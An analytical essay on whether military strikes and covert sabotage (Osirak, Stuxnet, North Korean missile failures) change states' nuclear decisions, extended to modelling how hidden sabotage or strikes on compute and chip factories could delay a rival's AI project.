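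During 2024 Israel struck Iran directly and badly weakened its allies, and Iran's leaders seem to have concluded that boasting about their nuclear programme might invite an attack. They tried to calm the region and quietly advanced research relevant to a weapon, but did not rush to build one. Military pressure appears to have made them both more interested in a bomb and more careful about seeming to want one. Someone who read only their public statements in late 2024 could have mistaken this caution for a change of aim.

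The bombing of June 2025 began two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. Within weeks, Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On Pauly's account, Iran had needed to believe in 2015 that negotiating would bring safety, and an attack during negotiations makes that harder to believe. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (September 2026) reported that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing. That summer, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that American intelligence agencies thought military action was unlikely to change Iran's negotiating position.

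Some evidence points the other way. Iran signed a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, although fighting had resumed by July. If the war brought Iran to sign, the strikes on its nuclear sites were only part of the reason, because the campaign had other priorities. Iran has also not built a bomb, as far as anyone has reported. It may have chosen not to, or been unable to with its plants in ruins and its uranium under constant watch.

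Iran's leaders could also have a stronger argument for a weapon without deciding to build one. They had good arguments for a weapon in 2003, with American armies on Iran's borders, but they halted most of the work. The war may have changed who makes the decision as well as the reasons for it, since anyone who replaced the leaders killed in 2026 may judge the risks differently. The fear that the attacks have strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb is reasonable, but so far it is based more on Iran's motives than on anything Iran is known to have ordered.

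### Iraq after Osirak

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual precedent, and historians can draw on evidence that came out after Saddam Hussein's fall. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises research by the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes Iraq's political push for a weapon before the strike as "inconsistent at best". The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and Iraq's foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had been caught misusing it.

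The bombing ended that route and led Saddam to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, calls the effects mixed, because the new programme had to take a slower, harder technical path and was grossly inefficient. Yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. The strike set back Iraq's ability to build a bomb but made it want one more, so it could count as a success or a failure depending on which effect is being judged.

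The reactor had also been the target of a deniable attack, the explosion at the French port in April 1979, which damaged the reactor cores and delayed their delivery by about six months. Iraq had them repaired and carried on. It seems to have treated the sabotage as an obstacle, whereas the open bombing two years later changed its policy, in the opposite direction from the one Israel wanted. In this case the deniable attack hardened Iraq's resolve less than the open one did, though one pair of attacks can't establish a rule.

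The precedent of Iraq in 1981 is hard to apply to Iran in 2025. Iraq had a barely organised nuclear ambition and one important building, while Iran had twenty years of experience with centrifuges, a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and a long-standing policy of keeping a bomb within reach. Iran already wanted that option, so an attack could not create the wish for it, but it could persuade Iran to build a bomb. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that states with advanced programmes may respond to a strike by intensifying their efforts and moving them underground.

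### What cross-national studies find

Comparing many countries might reveal a pattern that single cases hide. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied why states attack nuclear facilities and what happens afterwards. But when they applied their research to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they asked whether force would significantly affect Iran's *ability* to build nuclear weapons. The answer would not show whether force changes what a government decides.

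Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* comes closer. It follows states that were seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012 and records, for each year, whether they expanded or reduced their facilities for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. It then compares years that came after a state faced a given foreign policy with years that did not.

| Policy the state faced | Reduced facilities: with policy / without | Expanded facilities: with policy / without |
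|---|---|---|
| Military dispute | 8.6% / 6.5% | 16.2% / 10.5% |
| Explicit military threat | 7.7% / 8.1% | 23.1% / 14.4% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6.3% / 9.1% | 16.4% / 14.4% |
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 12.2% / 5.1% | 15.5% / 14.1% |

Petrovics concludes that coercion carries the greatest risk of backfiring and that lasting offers of cooperation work best. The figures for explicit threats cover only 26 country-years. Expansion followed in six of those, compared with about four expected at the normal rate.

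The results for military disputes are firmer. States facing a dispute have 1.9 times the odds of expanding their facilities (β = 0.64) and 2.8 times the odds of reducing them (β = 1.03), where β is the study's estimated coefficient and $e^{\beta}$ is the factor that multiplies the odds. Cooperation agreements are associated with only 1.8 times the odds of reduction. These results are more consistent with force making programmes unpredictable than with force mainly backfiring.

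They also mix lost capacity with changed decisions. If bombers destroy a plant, the state has fewer facilities the next year, just as it would if its government had closed the plant voluntarily. Some of the reductions that follow military disputes may therefore be only damage. Expansion is better evidence of a decision, because damage from an attack cannot cause it. The study describes both Iraq and Syria as redoubling their efforts after Israel bombed their reactors, but its own data show no year in which Syria expanded its facilities.

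The study does not test covert sabotage, which would be difficult to include because researchers can only count the sabotage they know about. The best-hidden sabotage would appear in the data as years without an attack.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Iran always faced several pressures at once. In 2012 alone, these included the oil embargo, the loss of its banking links, open American preparations to bomb its deepest plant, talk of an Israeli strike and the murder of another scientist. Any of these could have contributed to the diplomatic opening in Oman. Foreign governments also tend to attack a programme when it is advancing quickly, so expansion after an attack might have happened anyway. Petrovics compares each year's policies with the next year's facilities, but this only partly solves the problem, because a plant can take years to build and rivals may anticipate it.

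Sabotage was neither necessary for Iran's restraint nor enough to produce it. Iran slowed its weapons work in 2003, before the known sabotage campaign, made a deal in 2013 after years of sabotage, and raised its enrichment level in 2021 within days of an explosion. Sabotage could still have been decisive in 2013, when sanctions were also severe and the offer of relief was credible. No other episode combines those conditions without sabotage, so there is no comparable case to test this against.

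The people who know most about why Iran made its decisions have reasons to mislead. Iranian leaders would rather present expansion as defiance and concessions as statesmanship than admit that they were afraid. American and Israeli officials like to believe that their operations worked. Records from the time would help, but governments seldom release them, and even good records may not settle the question. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. After Israel stole Iranian files on the programme in 2018, some analysts called that judgement wrong, but Pauly considers the files consistent with it. Nobody has published comparable Iranian files on the decisions of 2013 or 2021.

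## How an attack the target never discovers could change its decision

Some of the people behind Stuxnet wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves for the broken centrifuges. One participant told Sanger that the attackers wanted the failures to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". They expected Iran to suspect bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. No two attacks were exactly alike, which helped to hide the pattern. By the attackers' own account, the plan worked. Iran fired people, and the IAEA heard that the engineers distrusted their instruments so much that they had posted colleagues inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

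An owner who never learns of an attack can't fear the next one, but it may still conclude that its project will fail, which would be coercion by denial. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, built a formal model of how this could happen. In the model, hidden sabotage makes a programme look less promising to its own leaders, who then yield to pressure they can see, such as economic sanctions. The sabotage does not coerce them by itself.

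### The model

A government owns a programme that will succeed with probability *b*, but it cannot observe *b* directly. It has to judge from test results, output and the like, which the model reduces to a single number, the signal *θ*. If nobody interferes, the signal equals the true chance of success. Under a hidden attack it falls to

$$\theta = \frac{b}{\gamma + 1}$$

where *γ* measures how badly the attack distorts the evidence. When *γ* is 1, the programme looks half as likely to succeed as it is. The attack does no physical damage in the model, so *b* itself stays the same. Real sabotage usually breaks things as well, but leaving the damage out shows what discouragement can achieve without it.

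Success is worth *V* to the owner, and giving up is worth zero. A rival threatens sanctions that will cost the owner *S* if it carries on. The owner carries on when its estimated chance of success, multiplied by *V*, exceeds *S*. If hidden attacks did not exist, it would know its true chance, *b*, and give up whenever *b* was below *S/V*. With the invented values *S/V* = 0.3 and *γ* = 1, it would give up any programme with less than a 30 per cent chance of success.

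Once such attacks are possible, the owner no longer knows whether to trust the signal. Let *p* be its belief, before it sees any results, that the rival lacks the capability (strictly, that an attack would cost the rival more than it was worth). Vićić and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side would gain by departing. In the one that interests them, every rival threatens sanctions, but only a capable one attacks. A signal *θ* then means a true chance of *θ* if the rival is incapable and (*γ* + 1)*θ* if it is capable. The paper weights the two cases by the owner's prior belief:

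$$\text{estimated chance} = p\,\theta + (1-p)(\gamma+1)\,\theta$$

Multiplying this by *V* and setting it equal to *S* gives the cutoff, the signal at which the owner is indifferent between going on and stopping:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{S}{V\,[\,p + (1-p)(\gamma+1)\,]}$$

With *p* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.20. A programme under attack shows a signal of 0.20 when its true chance is 0.40. Its owner thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.40, so it estimates 0.30 and is about to give up. The attack has therefore raised the true chance below which the owner gives up, from 0.30 to 0.40.

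The table shows this line for three values of *p*. The last two columns use a corrected calculation, explained below.

| Owner's belief that the rival lacks the capability (*p*) | Line if attacked | Line if not attacked | Corrected, if attacked | Corrected, if not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

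An attack works best on an owner who thinks sabotage is very unlikely. At *p* = 0.9 the owner takes nearly all its bad results at face value and abandons programmes with a better than even chance of success. At *p* = 0.1 it assumes somebody is tampering with the evidence and corrects for almost all of the distortion.

If no attack comes, fear of one makes the owner more willing to continue, because it blames genuine bad news on sabotage. At *p* = 0.1, its threshold for stopping falls to a 16 per cent chance of success, from the 30 per cent it would use if such attacks were impossible. (One sentence in the paper puts the new threshold above 0.30, but the formula and the conclusions drawn from it require the lower figure.) Vićić and colleagues warn that a state should therefore be very cautious about persuading others that it has a capability it lacks.

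### A correction to the weights

The paper's formula does not account for a low signal being evidence of an attack. With *γ* = 1, an attack squeezes every programme's signal into the lower half of the scale. If all values of *b* are equally likely beforehand, signals below 0.5 are therefore twice as common under attack. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief on new evidence, an owner that started at *p* = 0.5 and sees a signal of 0.20 should raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from a half to two-thirds. It then puts its chance of success at 0.33 instead of 0.30 and carries on.

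As the table shows, the correction reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. The owner's estimate lies between *θ* and 2*θ*, however it weights the two cases. As long as the owner allows any chance that nobody is attacking, it underrates a programme that is under attack.

Hidden attacks do not make owners give up more often overall, however. At *p* = 0.5, with the paper's weights, owners abandon 40 per cent of programmes when the rival is capable and 20 per cent when it is not. The average is 30 per cent, the same as if hidden attacks did not exist. With the corrected weights, it is 27 per cent. Hidden attacks therefore help the capable state but hurt states that can only threaten sanctions.

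Even a state that can carry out such attacks can end up worse off for it. Suppose that stopping a programme that would have succeeded is worth 100 to the attacker, that it loses nothing by imposing sanctions, and that *p* = 0.1. By the paper's formula, attacking is then worth on average 3.7 more than holding back, because an owner that expected an attack and did not suffer one would be especially bold. But attacking leaves the state only 0.5 better off than if such attacks were impossible. If each attack sets the state back 2, it will keep attacking and still end up worse off than without the capability. It would do better to renounce the capability, but the owner would have little reason to believe it.

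The model also requires a cost that the owner can avoid by giving up. If that cost, *S*, is zero, the cutoff is zero, and the owner carries on however poor its prospects look. Sanctions are the obvious example, but Vićić and colleagues observe that any expense the owner would save by stopping has the same effect.

### Whether Stuxnet made Iran doubt itself

The evidence that Iran's engineers lost confidence comes mostly from the attackers. Sanger's sources spoke anonymously and, as Langner remarks, seemed eager to take credit. Langner inferred a similar aim from the code. He thinks the attackers wore the plant down slowly partly to make the Iranians' control systems "appear beyond their understanding". The code can show what the attackers were trying to do, but it is poor evidence for his further claim that the worm drove the engineers crazy.

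It is much less clear that Iran's leaders lost confidence in the programme. Their most obvious measure of success was the quantity of low-enriched uranium, and monthly output rose while the centrifuges were breaking. This rise hid any effect of the worm, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*. The news reaching the leaders may have been improving even as the engineers' news got worse. The firings don't show that the leaders despaired either, because a government that blames its staff can replace them and carry on. The model leaves out this option.

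The shutdowns of whole groups of centrifuges showed that Iran also suspected sabotage before anyone had identified the worm. It had good reason to, since the CIA had for years been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supply chain, including power supplies that blew up. So *p* was probably well below 1 even in 2009, and the worm would have discouraged Iran less than it would have discouraged an unsuspecting owner.

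Vićić and colleagues base their case mainly on timing. They argue that Iran had little interest in bargaining before 2007 and grew more receptive while the worm was still secret, and that a back channel to Washington was forming by late 2010. They think the talks that led to the 2015 deal already had enough momentum to continue by the time details of the worm came out. They accept that nobody can know whether the talks would have begun without the worm.

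But Iran had accepted limits before Stuxnet existed. In 2003 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment temporarily. According to Langner, Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, said two years later that Iran had accepted the suspension only in areas where it had no technical problems. Iran evidently kept working on the parts that did have problems, whereas a discouraged owner would have stopped work on them.

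The dates after 2010 also fit the model badly. Once Iran knew about the worm, it had less reason to blame its own engineers, so the model implies that it should have become harder to coerce, yet its main concessions came in 2013 and 2015. Heavier sanctions can explain those concessions even if Iran never lost confidence in its project. In the invented example, doubling the cost of sanctions raises the line from 0.30 to 0.60 for an owner that knows its chances exactly, which is more than the hidden attack achieves at any value of *p* in the table. Early doubts may still have made Iran's leaders more willing to start talks, but no published evidence shows that they had any.

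Vićić and colleagues also look at how Iran behaved once it knew what its enemies could do. Their model implies that Iran would suspect sabotage more readily and be harder to discourage. After the explosion at Natanz in July 2020, accusations against Israel came quickly, and Benny Gantz, Israel's defence minister, replied that not every event in Iran was "necessarily related to us". After the blackout of April 2021, Iran's foreign minister told lawmakers that the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the nuclear talks, because Natanz could now be filled with better machines. Both reactions fit the model. But an explosion at a nuclear plant would make almost any government suspect sabotage, whether or not it had heard of Stuxnet, so failures that looked like ordinary breakdowns would be a better test.

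They also suggest that Stuxnet may have been more effective than the bombing of June 2025, which did much more damage but left Iran refusing to negotiate over enrichment. That contrast has weakened since they wrote, because Iran signed a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, during an open war. The two cases also differ in far more than secrecy. For example, by 2025 Iran had already seen an American president abandon a deal.

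### North Korea's missile tests

Early in 2014 President Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to spoil its test launches, according to *America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The Irish Times. Many failures followed, including seven of North Korea's eight tests in 2016 of the Musudan, a missile with enough range to reach the American base on Guam. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken* reports that even people inside the agencies that ran the operation found it nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any particular failure.

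The more often new missiles fail without sabotage, the less suspicious the Musudan's seven failures in eight tests look. The Star-Advertiser article cites experts who put the normal failure rate for development flights at 5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, if each test fails independently of the others, a run that bad would happen less than once in a million times. But new designs often do far worse. 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017) cites America's Vanguard rocket, which by its count also failed in seven of its first eight launches. If a new missile naturally fails 80 per cent of the time, a run like the Musudan's is about as likely as not. 38 North concluded that sabotage was not needed to explain the failures, and blamed political pressure for hurried retests.

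Lewis (2017), in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, was more sceptical still. Of the 66 missiles North Korea had launched since the start of 2014, 51 had succeeded. Twelve of the 15 failures involved four systems it had never tested before, while its older Scud and Nodong missiles kept working. This is good evidence that sabotage did not cripple the missile force, but weaker evidence that no sabotage took place, because an attacker who wanted to slow North Korea down would concentrate on the new designs.

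In the distortion model, Kim Jong Un's beliefs about the failures matter more than their actual cause. In the autumn of 2016, before the press described the American operation, he reportedly ordered a hunt for spies and an inquiry into whether the United States was sabotaging the tests. Vićić and colleagues contrast this response with the firings in Iran. Kim built apartment towers for his missile scientists, held galas for them and gave at least one a piggyback ride. He seems to have blamed infiltrators for the failures and kept trusting the engineers, as the model would predict for a ruler with a low *p*.

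He might have persisted even if he had suspected nothing. The Kim family has long regarded nuclear missiles as the guarantee of its survival, so *V* is very large. If *S/V* were 0.05 instead of 0.3, an attack on an unsuspecting owner, at *p* = 0.9, would raise the line only from 0.05 to 0.09, and almost any programme would continue. North Korea's persistence is therefore a poor test of whether suspicion protected its programme.

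Vićić and colleagues think discouragement may be especially useful against an owner that values its programme this much, because raising the costs alone is unlikely to change its decision. Their model gives only limited support for this, because halving the apparent chance of success has the same effect on the decision as doubling the sanctions, whatever the programme is worth. Discouragement works better only if the attacker has run out of ways to make the sanctions heavier, as may be the case with North Korea.

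If the Musudan's failures discouraged North Korea, they led it to switch to a different missile. In May 2017 it successfully tested the Hwasong-12, which used a different engine from the Musudan's, according to 38 North's *North Korea's New Hwasong-12 Missile* (2017). The model doesn't allow for an owner that loses faith in one design but keeps its goal, because the owner can only carry on or give up. 38 North expected cyberattacks to cause a delay of a few years at most.

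North Korea has continued the programme since. In October 2026 it launched a "hypersonic" ballistic missile, which Panda (2026) considers its most significant new strategic weapon since it revealed an intercontinental missile in 2025 (*How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*). Zwirko (2026) inferred from satellite images that it had apparently tested a long-range missile engine in November, at about the time President Trump was suggesting a meeting with Kim (*North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine as Trump sought Kim*).

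Reports of sabotage can also change the beliefs of governments that nobody has attacked. The Diplomat's *'Left-of-Launch' Cyber Efforts Against North Korea* suggests that Russian engineers might now wonder about their Bulava missile's string of failed tests, although all the signs point to domestic causes. The model implies that such suspicions make an owner bolder, because if sabotage caused the failures, the programme must be better than it looked. According to the article, however, leaders who doubt that their missiles will work may become more cautious, or else paranoid and unpredictable.

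The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that an attack corrupts the evidence but does not change the true chance of success. If saboteurs could also damage the finished weapon, learning about them would give the owner a reason to expect failure. Suspicion should therefore encourage an owner that expects to shut the saboteurs out, as Iran could hope to do once it had found the worm, but it may discourage an owner that expects them to get back in.

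### Whether hidden sabotage could discourage an AI project

Vićić and colleagues expect advances in generative AI to make this kind of attack easier, but they do not consider AI projects as targets, so extending the model to them is an inference. AI projects look like suitable targets in one respect, because a developer can easily blame its own choices for a disappointing AI model.

Rivals' public successes are the main obstacle to such an attack. A developer with a disappointing model can see that other companies have built better ones with similar chips and methods, and a saboteur inside the developer's data centre can't alter that evidence. As an invented example, suppose a project's true chance of success is 0.40 and a hidden attack makes it look like 0.20. At *p* = 0.9, the paper's formula puts the owner's estimate at 0.22, and with *S/V* at 0.3 the owner gives up. If the owner also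 sees public evidence that similar projects succeed 60 per cent of the time, and gives it the same weight as its own results, its estimate rises to 0.41 and it carries on.

A project's owner can still doubt its own team after others have succeeded with the same method. Pakistan had already made enriched uranium with the centrifuge design that Iran was struggling with, and in Langner's account it needed only two years, so Iran could trust the design and still doubt its own engineers. An AI developer might likewise trust the method and doubt its team. But it would have less drastic options than giving up, such as hiring other people, adopting methods that rivals have published, or running the training again.

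The argument from rivals' successes is weakest for the leading project, which is also the one Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop. Nobody has publicly shown that superintelligence can be built, so the first developer to attempt it would have no finished example to reassure it. But the leader would still have its own record. If its last several models had each improved on the one before, it would probably respond to one bad result by looking for a fault.

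Giving up would also have to save the owner something. Stopping a very expensive training run saves money, but the owner has already bought the chips and can use them to answer customers' queries or try another approach. If the owner believes a rival is close to a decisive lead, *V* may be so large that even a small chance of success seems worth pursuing. Open sanctions could raise the cost of continuing, but only if the government that imposed them would lift them once the project ended.

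A further difficulty is that the MAIM proposal relies on rivals expecting sabotage, whereas discouragement works best on an owner who does not suspect any. At *p* = 0.1 the hidden attack moves the line only from 0.30 to 0.32, or to 0.31 with the corrected weights. Vićić and colleagues note the same conflict between keeping a capability secret and advertising it as a deterrent. Because the MAIM proposal is public, a developer with an unexpectedly poor model now has some reason to look for an intruder before it doubts its method.

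## How long attacks on computing power could delay an AI project

An owner that blames an intruder for its setbacks may still believe in the project, but it has to replace whatever the intruder destroyed. For an AI project, the largest physical loss would be computing hardware. The delay depends at least as much on how quickly new chips arrive as on how many the attack destroys.

### Why the loss of chips fades

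In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually double about as fast. About 84 per cent of the computing power that exists in two years would then be in chips that have not been made yet, so an attack today could not destroy it.

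Suppose an owner's stock doubles every *T* months, and a single attack destroys a share *f* of it while new chips keep arriving as planned. In multiples of the present stock, the owner would have had $2^{t/T}$ after *t* months, but now has $2^{t/T} - f$. It would have reached *m* times the present stock when $2^{t/T} = m$, and now reaches it when $2^{t/T} = m + f$. The delay is the time between those two dates:

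$$\text{delay} = T\log_2(m+f) - T\log_2 m = T\log_2\left(1+\frac{f}{m}\right)$$

The table applies this to an attack that destroys 90 per cent of the stock. The six-month column uses the growth rate assumed in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI.

| Compute the project needs | Delay if stock doubles every 9 months | Delay if stock doubles every 6 months | Delay if growth depends on the surviving chips (9 months) |
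|---|---|---|---|
| The present stock | 8.3 months | 5.6 months | 30 months |
| 4 times the present stock | 2.6 months | 1.8 months | 30 months |
| 10 times the present stock | 1.1 months | 0.7 months | 30 months |

The number of missing chips is the same in every row, but by the time the owner has ten times its present stock, it is adding nearly as many chips every month as are missing. The delay is also proportional to *T*, so anything that slows a rival's supply of chips, such as export controls, also lengthens the delay caused by destroying its existing chips.

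In the last column, the owner can add new chips only in proportion to those it still has, for instance because it buys them with what the existing chips earn. If an attack destroys nine-tenths of the stock, the owner has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had at every later date. With the stock doubling every nine months, growing tenfold takes 9 × log₂10, or about 30 months, so the owner stays that far behind permanently.

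Chips fit the fading case much better. Factories in East Asia make most of them, and those factories keep working when a data centre on another continent burns down. The biggest buyers can also pay for chips with profits from older businesses. A young company that earns its money by renting out its chips is closer to the last column, because it would lose income along with the hardware.

The formula somewhat understates the delay, because a project needs a certain amount of computing and loses the work that the missing chips would have done. If a project that would have finished its computing in 12 months loses 90 per cent of its stock at the start, and *T* is nine months, it finishes in 17 months. That is a delay of five months, compared with four under the formula. A project that was three years from finishing would be two months late instead of three weeks, so the delay still shrinks when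 the project has longer to run, but more slowly than the formula implies.

### Centrifuges, chips and the factories that make them

Centrifuges do not fit either case. They do not produce other centrifuges, so breaking them at Natanz did not slow the workshops that made new ones. But the workshops' output was not doubling every few months either. When machines arrive at a steady rate, the delay is simple:

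$$\text{delay} = \frac{\text{machines lost}}{\text{machines arriving per month}}$$

Losing 984 centrifuges set Iran back by the time needed to install replacements, which was about four months at its fastest pace and eight at its slower one. The delay is the same whether the plant aims for 10,000 machines or 50,000, because later deliveries are no larger than earlier ones. Losing a given share of its machines therefore delays an enrichment plant by a fixed number of months, but it delays a fast-growing AI project less the further the project is from its target, because the project's later deliveries are larger.

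Centrifuges are also more fragile than chips. A rotor spinning at very high speed can break when it loses power, as many apparently did in the Natanz blackout of April 2021. A chip that loses power usually works again when the power returns. Fire and water are more serious threats to chips, and a data centre's transformers and cooling equipment can be hard to replace.

Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges in storage. Few companies leave AI chips idle, but at any given moment most chips in a large economy are not being used for the most advanced project. They are processing customers' queries or belong to other firms, and a determined government could reassign them to that project.

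The closest Iranian parallel to an attack on chip production is the July 2020 explosion, which delayed Iran's advanced centrifuges by about two years. If the stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, the chips arriving over the next year will amount to 1.5 times the present stock, and those arriving over the next two years will amount to 5.3 times. Stopping production for a year would therefore remove more computing power than destroying every existing AI chip.

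How long that loss would last depends on how production restarts. If the factories reopened after a year at the output they would have reached anyway, an owner that needed ten times its present stock would be less than two months late. If output had to resume growing from where it had stopped, the owner would reach that stock, and every later milestone, a year late. Rebuilding a damaged factory seems much more like the second case.

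Even if chip factories are untouched, an owner may struggle to buy extra chips to replace those it has lost. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that companies planning more compute consistently name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. An owner in a hurry would have to outbid other buyers, leaving them short of chips. The fading formula does not depend on such extra purchases, since it counts only chips that were already on their way.

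It assumes that a data centre will be ready for those chips. FPRI warns that small shortages of copper or of the steel used in transformers can delay a data centre's completion by years. If an attack destroyed buildings and power equipment as well as chips, new chips might arrive on time but sit in a warehouse. The delay would then depend on builders and electricians, whose output takes longer than nine months to double.

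### A model of open strikes

One published model estimates how open military strikes on compute would affect American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the quality of the methods. A new method that halves the computing needed for a given capability doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would.

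The model starts from a forecast of the world's AI compute and divides it between the two countries using Epoch AI's data on data centres and other estimates. China has about 14 per cent of the total. The model lowers this to 9 per cent by the time of the strikes, assuming that controls will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote access. Another model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much algorithmic progress that compute would support. The strikes remove some of the compute, and the delay is how much later each country reaches the effective compute it needs.

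| Strikes | What they destroy | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal | Chip production instead | Peak delay nearly ten times as long |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip production together | Peak delay not much longer, but later strikes stay effective |
| Maximal | 90 per cent of existing compute, then 90 per cent of what comes online each month | Much longer delays |

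The delay in the model is roughly one to five years. Strikes in the last year before superintelligence delay it by at most three years in all the model's scenarios.

The results for existing compute and for maximal strikes both agree with the fading formula, though the agreement is less obvious for maximal strikes. An attacker that destroys nine-tenths of the stock, and then nine-tenths of everything that arrives, keeps the owner at a tenth of its planned compute for as long as the attacks continue. The 30-month column of the first table shows this case. A single raid on data centres, however destructive, therefore does not cause a lasting delay, which requires repeated attacks or a halt to chip production.

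Strikes on chip production work best years ahead, before the owner has installed the chips it will need. Strikes on existing chips set the owner back most just before it finishes, when little new compute is still to come. But few governments would start a war over superintelligence years ahead, because they wouldn't have enough evidence that it was coming. By the time they did, most of the necessary chips would already be installed.

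### Pooling what survives

In the model, the defending government can also respond to an attack by seizing the surviving chips and giving them to its leading developer. The model assumes that this developer gets nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and of all later deliveries, and that it stops serving customers so it can use all its compute for research. This almost cancels the delay from the medium strikes. After weaker strikes on chip production alone, the leading developer can end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

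Suppose the leading developer has a quarter of the country's chips (an invented figure). In the model, such a developer initially uses 37 per cent of its best compute to serve customers, so just under 16 per cent of the country's chips are doing its research. If strikes destroy half of all the chips and the government pools the rest, the developer's research gets 45 per cent of the original total, nearly three times as much as before. The attacker has to destroy more than 82 per cent of the chips before the project loses any research compute.

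Seizing nine-tenths of a country's chips would be very disruptive, since banks, hospitals and millions of customers may depend on them. A government might well do it in a war, but it would probably take months, and chips of different makes in scattered data centres do not automatically form one useful cluster. In the model, the transfer happens in the same month as the attack, so the model probably overstates how much the seized chips would offset the loss.

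A government can also use up this reserve before an attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its compute in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match American ones. A country that had already concentrated its compute would have much less left to reassign after an attack, so the same loss would delay its leading project for longer.

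### The assumptions behind one to five years

The model assumes that the owner keeps building at the planned pace. Its author concedes in a note that private investors and insurers would probably avoid data centres that had become military targets, and that the results apply to a government willing to spend whatever it takes to stay on schedule. If the government did not replace the private money, the delay could be much longer than the model estimates. But the delay would then result from the owner's choice as well as from the damage.

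The effect on algorithmic progress is harder to judge. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so destroying chips slows the search for better methods, but research capacity falls by a smaller proportion than compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, research capacity grows half as fast as compute, so it scales with the square root of compute. If the same relation held after an attack, losing 90 per cent of the chips would leave 32 per cent of the research capacity, and losing 99 per cent would leave 10 per cent. This would explain why the last few surviving chips matter so much in the strike model. However, the figures in *Agreements Have a Clock* are illustrative, and nobody has observed a leading laboratory trying to work with a tenth of its compute.

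Better methods also shorten the delay directly. A rule of thumb in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years, less than the 30 months that the stock of chips takes to grow tenfold. Algorithmic progress can account for the difference. If, to use an invented figure, better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, then effective compute doubles every four and a half months, counting the growth in chips. A lasting tenfold loss of chips then sets the project back 15 months. After a single attack that destroys 90 per cent of the stock, the owner regains today's effective compute in 5.7 months, compared with 8.3 months without better methods. The 15 and 5.7 month figures assume that methods improve as fast after the attack as before, which is optimistic for the owner.

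The three-year ceiling also assumes that AI systems will do much of the research on better AI, so that methods improve very quickly near the end. Barnett and Scher similarly warn that a country that already had AI able to automate AI research might break out very quickly even with limited compute, and that reversing its progress could mean deleting those systems. An attack on chips would leave copies of the systems intact. But if automated research needs huge experiments, scarce compute would slow it, and the delay could exceed three years.

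The one-to-five-year range is best read as the result of one plausible set of forecasts. The general pattern seems more reliable than the numbers, because one-off losses matter less as the supply of computing power grows, and this doesn't depend on any particular theory of superintelligence.

### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 are the best public evidence so far of how quickly an owner can repair a bombed data centre. The strikes were overt, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for them.

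Amazon's forecasts grew worse over time. At first it expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). At the end of April it still expected to restore operations within several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it announced that it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

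Six months is already longer than Natanz took to recover from the 2021 blackout. Iran could take old centrifuges out of storage and put them back into the same halls, whereas Amazon has to replace damaged buildings, power supplies and equipment. This supports the suspicion that the time needed to repair a damaged site will often depend on its buildings rather than its chips.

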